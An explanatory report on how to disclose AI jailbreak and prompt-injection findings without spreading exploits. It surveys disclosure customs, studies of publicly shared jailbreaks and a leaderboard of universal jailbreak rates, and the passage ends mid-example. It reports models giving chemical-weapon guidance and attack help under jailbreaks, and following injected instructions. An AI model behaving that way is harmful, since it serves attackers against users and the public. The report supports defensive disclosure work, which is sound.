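# Disclosing and Correcting AI Vulnerability and Red-Team Findings Without Spreading Exploits

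## What is an AI vulnerability, and how does coordinated disclosure work?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness in a product to the people who can fix it and the people it puts at risk. Software companies and independent researchers have developed customs for it over more than three decades. Testers of AI systems now have to decide how far those customs apply to their work, especially to large language models. These are the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and they produce text from patterns learned from very large collections of writing. When someone finds a way to make such a model give dangerous help, the description that lets the developer fix the weakness may also let an attacker exploit it, as with other software.

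### The terms

A chatbot on a garden shop's website can provide harmless examples. The shop has told it to answer questions about plants, keep the staff discount code secret and stay polite.

A flaw, the broadest of these terms, is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or use policy, whether or not anyone intends harm. An example is a shop's chatbot that is occasionally rude to customers. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. If the chatbot reveals a discount code to some customers who press for it, for instance, the shop loses money. An exploit is the working means of using the vulnerability, in this case the exact message that gets the chatbot to reveal the code. A report can describe a vulnerability without including the exploit, and much of the debate about publication concerns how far the two can be separated.

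A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add a classifier, a second program that screens the conversation and blocks parts of it. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, wording that gets a polite chatbot to write an insulting limerick is a jailbreak, though not a very dangerous one.

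In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model will read while working for someone else, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a compost supplier might hide a line in its product page that makes the shop's chatbot end its summary of the page by praising the compost. The severity depends on what the system can access. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a basic chatbot might not be vulnerable to prompt injection, while a system with access to email or a calendar needs defences.

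Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission or in good faith, to find its flaws. The shop could pay two students to spend an afternoon trying to coax out the discount code. The practice is older in computer security, where a red team imitates a realistic adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI red teams for often attacking the model alone, since a real attacker takes the easiest way into the whole system.

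Some differences in terminology are only professional habit. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared form for reporting AI flaws, defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. It notes that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a vulnerability first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. It is a compromise between silence and immediate publication. Suppose a researcher discovers a bug in a web browser that lets a malicious page read saved passwords. If she says nothing, users stay exposed and someone less scrupulous may find the same bug. If she publishes everything at once, users will know about the bug and the vendor (the company that makes the browser) will be under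 pressure to act, but thieves could exploit it before a fix exists. Vendors tended to prefer silence, and researchers who lost patience with them published in full, partly to force repairs.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability (the finder) privately sends the vendor a description of it and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor's engineers repeat those steps to confirm the report, work out which versions are affected, then write and test a fix. From the first report until publication, the finding is under embargo, meaning that only the finder and those she has asked to fix it know about it. How long an embargo should last is disputed. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with a public advisory that names the affected versions, describes the harm and tells users what to install. The advisory also credits the finder, which may be her only reward for keeping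 the finding private for months. Following the process gives her some protection too, since, as Cattell and colleagues note, it is a way to demonstrate good faith and avoid a legal fight.

If a vendor does not answer, or many vendors have the same bug, a coordinator can step in. This third party passes reports to all affected developers and arranges the publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988. Its staff described their experience in a manual (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), which continues as a web edition, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The guide reduces the process to two questions that the holder of a finding keeps asking: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell? The process ends when there is nothing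 more to do and no one else to tell.

CERT/CC declines to call its guide's recommendations correct or ideal, and says that decades of cases have produced no single right answer to many disclosure controversies. Expectations also change. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a vulnerability in the most popular browser by advising people to use a different one, which many considered scandalous at the time. The guide suggests that the equivalent today might be advice to use a different bank.

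A system of public records has developed around this process. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the non-profit MITRE manages, has given publicly known vulnerabilities standard identifiers. Companion schemes name the affected product, classify the weakness and score its severity, so that a hospital's technicians, for example, can check whether their machines are affected. Governments now rely on both the process and the records. Cattell and colleagues list American rules that require civilian federal agencies to adopt disclosure policies, and European rules that require software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process.

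### What changes with an AI model

Many problems in AI products fit the usual pattern of a software vulnerability, with a named product and identifiable affected versions. In April 2024, CERT/CC published an advisory, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), about a widely used framework for building models. An attacker could put code inside a model file and redistribute it, and the code might then run on the machine of anyone who loaded the file. The advisory concerns versions built before Keras 2.13.

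A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request despite its training to refuse. That training makes refusal likely, but the tendency is spread over billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. There is usually also no version at which the jailbreak stops working. The developer can retrain the model, change its design, put a new filter in front of it or, as Cattell and colleagues also mention, redefine what the model is for. None of these is like correcting a bounds check, and even after retraining, the old behaviour may return in a later version.

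*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI systems, and whether everyone should presume such systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private disclosure unnecessary. Private disclosure is unnecessary for the general fact that jailbreaks exist, but it is useful for a particular working technique, which gives an attacker more information and which the developer can often do something about.

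An early case shows how awkward disclosure can be when there is no fix. In *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the AI security company Preamble says that it privately reported what is now known as prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. The model, GPT-3, could not be repaired quickly. Months later the vulnerability was still there, other researchers found it independently, and it went viral on Twitter. Preamble had followed the manual's advice to finders, but no fix arrived during the embargo. This is Preamble's own account, and the company has an interest in having been first, but the sequence is to be expected when there is no fix to end the private stage.

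Security engineers have dealt with vulnerabilities they cannot fully fix before. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that cannot be patched in general, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between the internet's networks and is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks known exploits, makes attacks harder and puts several layers of defence around the weak part. The situation is more common in AI. Sinha and colleagues say that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and that more than a decade of study has brought little progress against doctored images that fool image classifiers.

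Confirming a vulnerability is also harder, because a language model may answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak works in 5% of independent attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as mistaken. An attacker who tries it twenty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.5%, twenty attempts will usually all fail, but two hundred will still give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Whether that counts as a fix depends on how much time and money each attempt takes, and on whether anyone at the company notices two hundred suspicious requests from one account.

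Disclosure first requires deciding what counts as a failure. Users expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless to the vendor. Cattell and colleagues argue that even a report of thousands may lead to nothing beyond the next scheduled retraining. A report becomes useful when it describes a repeatable way to get past the filter. At the other extreme, some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once. Most reports fall somewhere between, and someone has to judge them case by case.

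Coordinated disclosure assumes that some vendor is best placed to fix a vulnerability, but an AI vulnerability may have no such vendor. CERT/CC faced this problem with vulnerability note VU#425163, which describes how attackers can cause misclassification in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The researchers who devised the original algorithm could write another paper, but that would not repair anything. The developers of the affected products could perhaps act, but nobody had a list of them, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a product contains such a classifier.

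With language models the list of developers is shorter, but one technique may still work on several companies' products. Longpre and colleagues call a flaw shared this way a "universal flaw". This report uses "universal jailbreak" differently, to mean one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, possibly on only one model. A finder's report should state separately whether the jailbreak also works on other models. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each company.

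In 2023, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. According to Sinha and colleagues, OpenAI patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. They think better coordination might have prevented this. They may be right, but Cattell and colleagues describe the paper as Google's own, so someone at Google presumably already knew about the vulnerability.

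Most companies run their consumer models on their own servers, and the public can reach them only through a website or a programming interface. A company can therefore change a hosted model for everybody in an afternoon, without waiting for users to install anything. But users cannot see which version they are using, and once the company has changed the model, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem or check that it is gone. CVE entries for such services are possible but rare. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that useful reports need to include the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, because one model family may be available through a website, a programming interface and other firms' products, each with different settings. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

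By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer cannot recall or patch the copies. Attackers can also study the model's internals and remove its safeguards. Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure timelines and coordination with more parties for vulnerabilities in such models. The extra time may help firms that use the model in their own products, since they can add filters or switch to a newer release. But copies on attackers' own computers will remain vulnerable however long disclosure is delayed.

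### Why "flaw", and what Coordinated Flaw Disclosure adds

Many AI failures fall outside the traditional security definition of a vulnerability. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by leaking secrets, changing data or taking down a service. Cattell and colleagues observe that a hiring model can be biased against a group without any of these effects, and without an attacker. They propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. They keep "vulnerability" for the narrower security cases, so their proposal mainly expands what people can report through an official channel.

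The definition used here is close to that of Longpre and colleagues and covers system behaviour that allows a breach of policy, written or implied. Cattell and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which measures behaviour against a document the vendor publishes. Under their Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), this document is an extended model card that describes the whole system in two parts. The "intent" part describes what the system is for, with numbers where possible. One of their examples is a malware detector with a promised false positive rate of 0.001 and false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer above a certain size. The "scope" part lists the system's limits, including known problems that the vendor will not or cannot resolve within the next year.

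A user who believes that a model has violated its model card submits one or more samples, with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor first checks that the samples show what the report claims, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the model's intent. It may also reject a report on statistical grounds if it thinks the user has picked unrepresentative cases. In ordinary software disclosure, a finder whose report is rejected can do little except go public. CFD lets the finder appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data and rule without a public dispute. An accepted flaw would enter a public list modelled on CVE.

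The system would also verify reports automatically and keep re-running the samples against later versions, since a problem that disappears in one version can return in the next. A "common use" clause would bring popular uses of a general-purpose model into scope even if the vendor never planned for them.

That clause matters because the vendor writes the card, and a company that promises little in it has little to violate. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a base model that the French company Mistral intended for others to build on. They concede that Mistral's card is too incomplete for their process. They also leave the threshold for "common" use, either a percentage of users or a number of deployments, to be set later, and a voluntary scheme gives vendors little reason to set it generously. Automatic re-testing creates a separate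 problem, because it requires storing samples. Those samples are evidence when the flaw is bias in a hiring model, but for a jailbreak they are a collection of exploits, some of which may still work, so whoever keeps them has to guard them.

Cattell's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, on the site of AI Village (a community of security and AI researchers), acknowledges that the paper leaves out the drawbacks of the process mostly because the process was untested. He planned to try parts of it at the second Generative Red Team, a public event where volunteers attack AI models.

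### One system or two

Not everybody accepts that AI needs its own arrangements. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, holds that AI is software and that its makers should apply the security practices the community already expects, including vulnerability management. Sinha and colleagues argue against separate disclosure centres for AI because attackers do not distinguish between AI weaknesses and conventional ones, and because failures in complex products often come from interactions between the model and the ordinary code around it. For weaknesses that cannot be patched, they propose a distinction that security databases already make, in which prompt injection, for example, is a class of weakness and each specific implementation of it is a separate vulnerability.

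The CVE catalogue has been slow to include machine-learning flaws. In 2021, the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* still considered, as a thought experiment, what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. Three years later, Cattell and colleagues pointed to two CVE identifiers for machine-learning systems themselves, as distinct from the many for supporting software. One concerned a product of the security firm Proofpoint, and the other a language model through which an attacker could run code on a remote machine. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector in 2019, CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note, but the case never received a CVE. This difference in treatment is hard to justify on principle, because all three findings concerned security products or plain security harms.

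CERT/CC's experience partly supports the one-system view. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* lists the difficulties its staff have met with AI, and most of them are familiar from earlier technologies, especially internet-connected household devices. New vendors are not ready to receive reports from strangers, and CERT/CC is repeating decades-old debates with them. Developers underestimate the attacks their products will face. They also build in third-party components, including models, without a plan for repairing them. These are organisational problems of a kind that has been overcome before.

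Two items on the list are less familiar. First, AI systems are often opaque even to the people who built them, which hampers the vendor's own testing, while a determined attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Second, CERT/CC reports that in conversations with AI developers, it is not always clear what policy they expect to follow or what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. A coordinator can press a slow vendor to act, but it is in a weaker position when the vendor responds promptly and nobody can say what would count as a fix.

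In practice the two approaches have begun to merge. In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team, which Carnegie Mellon University says is to "analyze and respond to threats and security incidents" that arise from AI. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that by 2026 the team and CERT/CC had agreed to review reports from the FLARE-AI form through CERT/CC's platform for software vulnerabilities, and to arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted. The form accepts flaws of every kind, as Cattell and colleagues wanted (Ghosh is an author of both papers). Its reports go to an institution that has handled software bugs since 1988, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues wanted.

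## Do published exploits help attackers more than defenders?

A published exploit reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. In software, some evidence suggests that publication makes vendors patch faster, and many published exploits never turn up in an attack. For AI systems, researchers have tested whether public jailbreaks still work, which is easier than counting how often people misuse them. The answer for AI therefore depends more on theory than the answer for software does.

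### The theory

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire asked when each of two contradictory clichés is right. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships.

Swire's model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. An army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy greatly and learns almost nothing from outsiders. Publishing a program's source code tells attackers little they couldn't learn by probing the program, and outsiders may contribute fixes. How much protection a secret gives depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attempts. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure*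 (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks these factors as high or low without giving them numbers.

Chatbots are close to the extreme case. Anyone with an account can try hundreds of wordings, read each reply, and post the successful wordings on a forum. By Swire's reasoning, a jailbreak that many people are looking for will not stay secret for long.

Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected to the model on a mailing list, telling Swire that computer security differs fundamentally from physical security because people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. The objection matters for AI because defenders cannot learn from attacks they cannot see. A company that hosts its own model can search its logs for a jailbreak once it knows what to look for, but it has no logs for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

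*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a body such as CERT/CC can influence when a vendor releases a patch by setting the length of the embargo before disclosure. Hurrying a patch costs the vendor money, while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks, so the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. A shorter embargo pushes the vendor to patch sooner, but if it is too short, attackers learn of the vulnerability before users have a patch.

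*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses a different model, a game between vendors, users and a hacker. The vendor discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update that fixes it, but some users may decide that installing the update isn't worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown vulnerabilities with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, he might never have found this one without the update, which reveals it while some users are still unprotected.

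Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that conclusions about software also hold for AI. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing its larger GPT-2 text generators over fears of misuse. Critics had responded with arguments from software security, such as that attackers would easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat.

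In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the effect of a publication depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge without it and whether each side can use it. A state intelligence agency may not need the help and a complete amateur may not be able to use it, so publication most helps people between those extremes, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A paper that describes an idea mainly helps people who could almost have thought of it themselves. Finished exploit code also helps people with very little skill, and a jailbreak that works when pasted into a chat window takes even less skill to use.

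They reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned that way, everything would be published, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

For defenders, it also matters whether a good fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the vulnerability, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

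Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be closer to the example of locks, where weaknesses are hard to fix. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it might also require surveillance of ordinary calls and raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

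But their examples mostly involve using AI to attack something else. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in the AI system itself, so a fix for a hosted model is easy to distribute, even if it stops only some versions of the attack.

### Evidence from software

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) gives the best-known estimate of how much disclosure speeds up repairs. It uses data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerability information, to compare how vendors responded with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, or about 2.4 times as likely. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

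Vendors also responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC was handling. Arora and colleagues suggest this may be due to CERT/CC's lines of communication with vendors and its analysis of the vulnerabilities. If so, a competent coordinator can also speed up repairs, without giving attackers anything.

The effect of publication on patching speed is hard to isolate because nobody chose at random which vulnerabilities to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long vulnerabilities went without a patch, using data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and his co-authors had released. The raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors, but they can mislead. If finders keep the most severe vulnerabilities private and vendors fix those first, private reports will appear to get faster repairs even if publicity would have sped up every repair. The 29 days are only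 a reasonable guess at the size of the effect in the early 2000s.

The evidence about attackers is harder to interpret, partly because datasets have counted exploit code as evidence of exploitation. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates that a vulnerability is exploitable, and publishing it is not itself an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) first found apparent evidence of exploitation for 5,620 vulnerabilities, but for 40% of them that evidence came from entries in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. Reclassifying those entries as proofs of concept reduced the number of vulnerabilities "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

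In the corrected data, the first evidence of exploitation comes a median of 298 days after disclosure, and the first recorded proof of concept a median of 610 days after. These figures don't establish that attackers usually act before any code is public, because the two medians may describe different sets of vulnerabilities and the data omit any exploit published earlier in a place the researchers did not track.

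Public exploit code and real attacks are "only loosely linked", according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Many vulnerabilities with public exploit code are never exploited, and many attacks use unpublished code. The study followed vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, between 2.25% and 4.75% of them had public exploit code, depending on the group of firms. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites an earlier finding by Allodi and Massacci that a proof of concept in Exploit-DB is not a good indicator of exploitation in the wild.

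Criminals' interest in an exploit seems to be a better indicator of whether it will be used. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined exploits for sale on a cybercrime market. Attackers had exploited 93% of the critical vulnerabilities traded there and 62% of the less severe ones, and exploits that attracted more attention on the market were more likely to be used. The market may not have caused the attacks, since sellers presumably choose vulnerabilities that buyers already want.

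Together, these studies suggest that publishing an exploit for a typical vulnerability adds few or no attacks. A finder has most reason to worry about reliable exploits for popular products that criminals are already keen to attack, but the studies provide much less evidence about these because they are too rare to noticeably affect an average.

### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

The early history of ChatGPT was a natural test of what happens when exploits are public from the start. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, shared by 803 user accounts. Most of these accounts shared only one, but 28 kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

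The researchers then combined a sample of the jailbreaks with questions that OpenAI's policy forbade. They ran these on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and measured the share of attempts that got an answer. The average success rate for jailbreaks from the main sharing communities was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

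These jailbreaks circulated openly between March and June, but their success rate hardly changed, so publicity did not lead to a quick fix. One of the five most effective had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's staff could have found them as easily as anyone else, so the company probably lacked a good defence or had other priorities.

The model had changed by November, and it seems to have begun reacting to the jailbreak prompts themselves rather than to what people were asking for. Without any jailbreak, the November version answered about 42% of the forbidden questions, since the list included fairly mild subjects such as legal and financial advice. Adding a well-known jailbreak reduced that to 10%. The model also refused to do simple sums when the question came with one of these jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts.

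That kind of safeguard is weak against small changes. Automatic methods of rewording the prompts brought the average success rate back to between 27% and 39%, usually within ten attempts. The best single prompt's success rate had fallen from nearly 100% in March to 48% in November, but one kind of rewording raised it to 86%. Publication therefore helped OpenAI block the exact prompts, but attackers kept most of the value of the underlying ideas.

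The jailbreaks also worked on products their inventors had not targeted. The best of them, written for ChatGPT, succeeded more than 90% of the time on models from four other companies or groups. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organisations, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

All these findings concern models that are now obsolete. The study also measured whether jailbreaks worked in a laboratory, not how many of the people who copied them went on to do harm.

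### Old techniques against the models of 2026

FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, ran a much larger test of known techniques in the summer of 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, public code and online forums, with a few of their own. They adapted most of them rather than copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation, a pattern Shen and colleagues had found three years earlier.

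They combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. They tried every attack on four companies' flagship models, using harmful requests from the domains of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and ran larger tests only on attacks that succeeded on at least half. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

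| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The costs are estimates for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first success. The $14,200 figure for the two stronger models is a statistical lower limit, not an amount anyone spent. If a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. A failed search does not prove that a model is secure, and this one left out the more expensive attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

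The techniques were available to all four developers, but only two had defences that withstood every combination. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI had begun deploying in 2025. They say that the developers of the weaker models could have avoided these failures with methods that other developers have publicly described and already use.

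This weakens the argument that publication forces repairs. Publication may have helped the two developers who invested in defences, though we cannot tell from the test whether they learned from the published techniques or from their own red teams. The other two models were not adequately repaired even though the techniques were public. Secrecy about those techniques can no longer protect the users of these models, so publicising them further would do little more harm. A public ranking at least lets customers see which companies have invested in defences.

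One result suggests that a developer can block old techniques selectively. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the newer model did no better in the other four domains. The improvement in biology is probably real, since the same automated graders recorded the ten on the older model, but the drop to zero likely overstates it. In a hand-checked sample, the graders missed about a third of the successful biology attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that succeeded on every biology request would register at only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

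A list of jailbreaking techniques may give attackers much less than a guide to combining them. On Grok 4.5, 6% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The random attacks used the same collection of techniques as the red-teamer, who had the advantage of knowing which ones tend to work together. FAR.AI removed details on how to combine techniques from the public version of its report.

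If an attacker can find a universal jailbreak for $58, a vendor gains very little protection by keeping one particular jailbreak secret, because the attacker can soon find another. If the same search fails on a model, working universal jailbreaks for it are scarce, and publishing one could give attackers something that most of them would not have found. Unfortunately, this means secrecy matters most for the developers who have done the most to defend their models.

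*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, describes a 2025 test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their attempts to obtain misinformation succeeded every time on the models from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time on those from Google and OpenAI. The article also reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies will not block them. A jailbreak may therefore already be in use when an honest finder keeps quiet about it.

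### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these considerations affect the length of an embargo. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that a few attackers already know. While she keeps quiet, they misuse it once a day. If she publishes it, misuse rises to 20 times a day until the developer fixes the model, and then stops.

| What happens | Misuses before the fix |
|---|---|
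| She reports privately, and the developer takes 60 days | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| She publishes at once, and the developer takes 5 days | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| She reports privately, and the developer takes 150 days | 150 × 1 = 150 |
| She publishes after 60 days of inaction, and the developer then takes 5 days | 60 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 160 |

The embargo is better if the developer needs less than 100 days to make the repair. Beyond that, immediate publication is better. Since publication makes misuse 20 times as frequent, it reduces total misuse only if it also makes the repair more than 20 times as fast.

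Arora and colleagues estimated that publication sped up software repairs by 29 days. With the same speedup, a 60-day repair would take 31 days, and there would be 620 misuses instead of 60. A five-day repair is demanding but possible for a hosted model, because its developer can act faster than a software company of the early 2000s. However, Shen and colleagues found public jailbreaks still working after months.

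The researcher also has to guess how quickly the developer will fix the flaw. If the repair will take either 60 or 150 days, and she has to choose at the start between publishing and waiting for the fix, she should publish only if she thinks the chance of the slower repair is above about 44%. She can avoid having to guess by telling the developer that she will publish after 60 days. If that deadline shortens a 150-day repair to 60 days, it prevents 90 misuses without her publishing anything before the fix.

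In the last line of the table, the developer has done nothing by day 60. Publishing then will lead to another 100 misuses, while waiting until day 150 will lead to only 90, so in this case alone the researcher should extend the embargo. But if researchers always do that, developers will learn to ignore deadlines. Publishing on the deadline therefore also encourages developers to take later reports seriously, a benefit the table leaves out. She may also be wrong to expect a repair by day 150. If it would have taken 200 days, publishing on day 60 is better even in this one case.

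Sometimes a developer is slow because it has doubts about the fix. The Spokesman-Review reports that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a way to get Claude to attack computer networks, and that the method still worked weeks later. Blocking it could also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. A deadline puts pressure on a neglectful developer, but it cannot resolve that kind of trade-off, and a rushed fix might block legitimate work.

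The example counts every misuse as equally harmful, although one serious attack may do more harm than thousands of minor ones. It also assumes that misuse rises at once and by a known amount. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Timm and colleagues measured that rise, and the software studies suggest that it would be close to zero for many exploits. The rise could be far more than 20-fold for a technique that criminals were already looking for.

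The table's most important omission is systems that are never patched. Suppose the first developer fixes its model after five days, but the published jailbreak also works on another company's product, where it causes two extra misuses a day. Over a year that adds 730 misuses, far more than any total in the table. A 60-day embargo would only delay them unless the researcher also told the second company and it acted before the embargo ended.

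Publishing a jailbreak may add little misuse of downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because attackers have an easier option. According to the New York Times article, people can now remove an open model's safeguards altogether with very little effort, and someone who has done that does not need a jailbreak. The main danger would then be that the same technique also works on hosted models whose safeguards attackers cannot remove. If publication did raise misuse of the downloaded copies from one case a day to 20, the yearly total would rise from 365 to 7,300, and it would continue at that rate because the developer cannot repair those copies. On these numbers the researcher should never publish, however slow the developer is.

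## Which details of a finding should be published, and which held back?

A researcher who decides to publish a finding must also decide which details to include. A finding about an AI system usually has six parts: the fact that a flaw exists, the systems that have it, the general class of technique, the working exploit, the harmful output the tester obtained, and the fix. Different readers need different parts, and some parts help an attacker far more than others.

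### The parts of a finding

| Part | Who needs it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Customers, regulators and the public | Confidence that a search can succeed |
| Which systems have it | Customers, and companies that build on those systems | A choice of target |
| The class of technique | Other developers, and researchers who design defences | A place to start looking |
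| The working exploit | The developer, and anyone checking the claim | Something to use at once, with little or no skill |
| The harmful output | Specialists who judge how dangerous it is | The harmful information itself, without needing the model |
| The fix | Other developers, and users who have to act | Hints about what the new defence looks for |

Knowing that a flaw exists does little to help an attacker if the model is easy to jailbreak anyway. It helps more if the model has resisted long searches, because attackers then learn that further effort might succeed. Customers usually still need to know about the flaw, since they may be relying on the safeguard.

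A description of a class of technique can be as vague as "a change of writing style" or so specific that a competent reader could write the exploit from it. Practical know-how, such as which techniques work well together, falls between the two, and FAR.AI removed it from the public version of its leaderboard report. A finder who is unsure how much her draft reveals could give it to a colleague who has never seen the exploit and time how long he takes to produce a working one.

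Once a developer has fixed a hosted model, an exploit is much less useful, at least against that model. But accurate instructions for a chemical weapon are just as dangerous after the fix, so no embargo makes them safe to publish. Very few people need to read them. A developer with the exploit can usually reproduce the output on its own model, and a specialist's opinion of the output is enough for the public. When Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages AI safety research, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he redacted his evidence of the chemical-weapon guidance that the model had given. He describes the report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), an article he wrote with Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI.

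Descriptions of the fix need care too. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what an update repaired, but they cannot do this with a hosted model, so the developer's description may be their best clue. Users rarely need to know more than the date of the change and whether they have to do anything.

Much of this caution is unnecessary when a flaw has no attacker. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a separate category. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, staff should weigh, among other factors, whether publicity will help people choose safer products without meaningfully helping malicious actors. A researcher can normally publish whole conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, which will make her report more convincing.

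### One finding, four readers

In this invented example, a researcher finds that three models give harmful chemical advice when she writes her requests in a particular style. Quince 4 and Medlar 2 are hosted models from different companies, and Sloe 1 is an open-weight model. In the reports below, "style X" replaces the style's name, which the real versions would include.

She writes to Quince's developer as soon as she has confirmed the finding:

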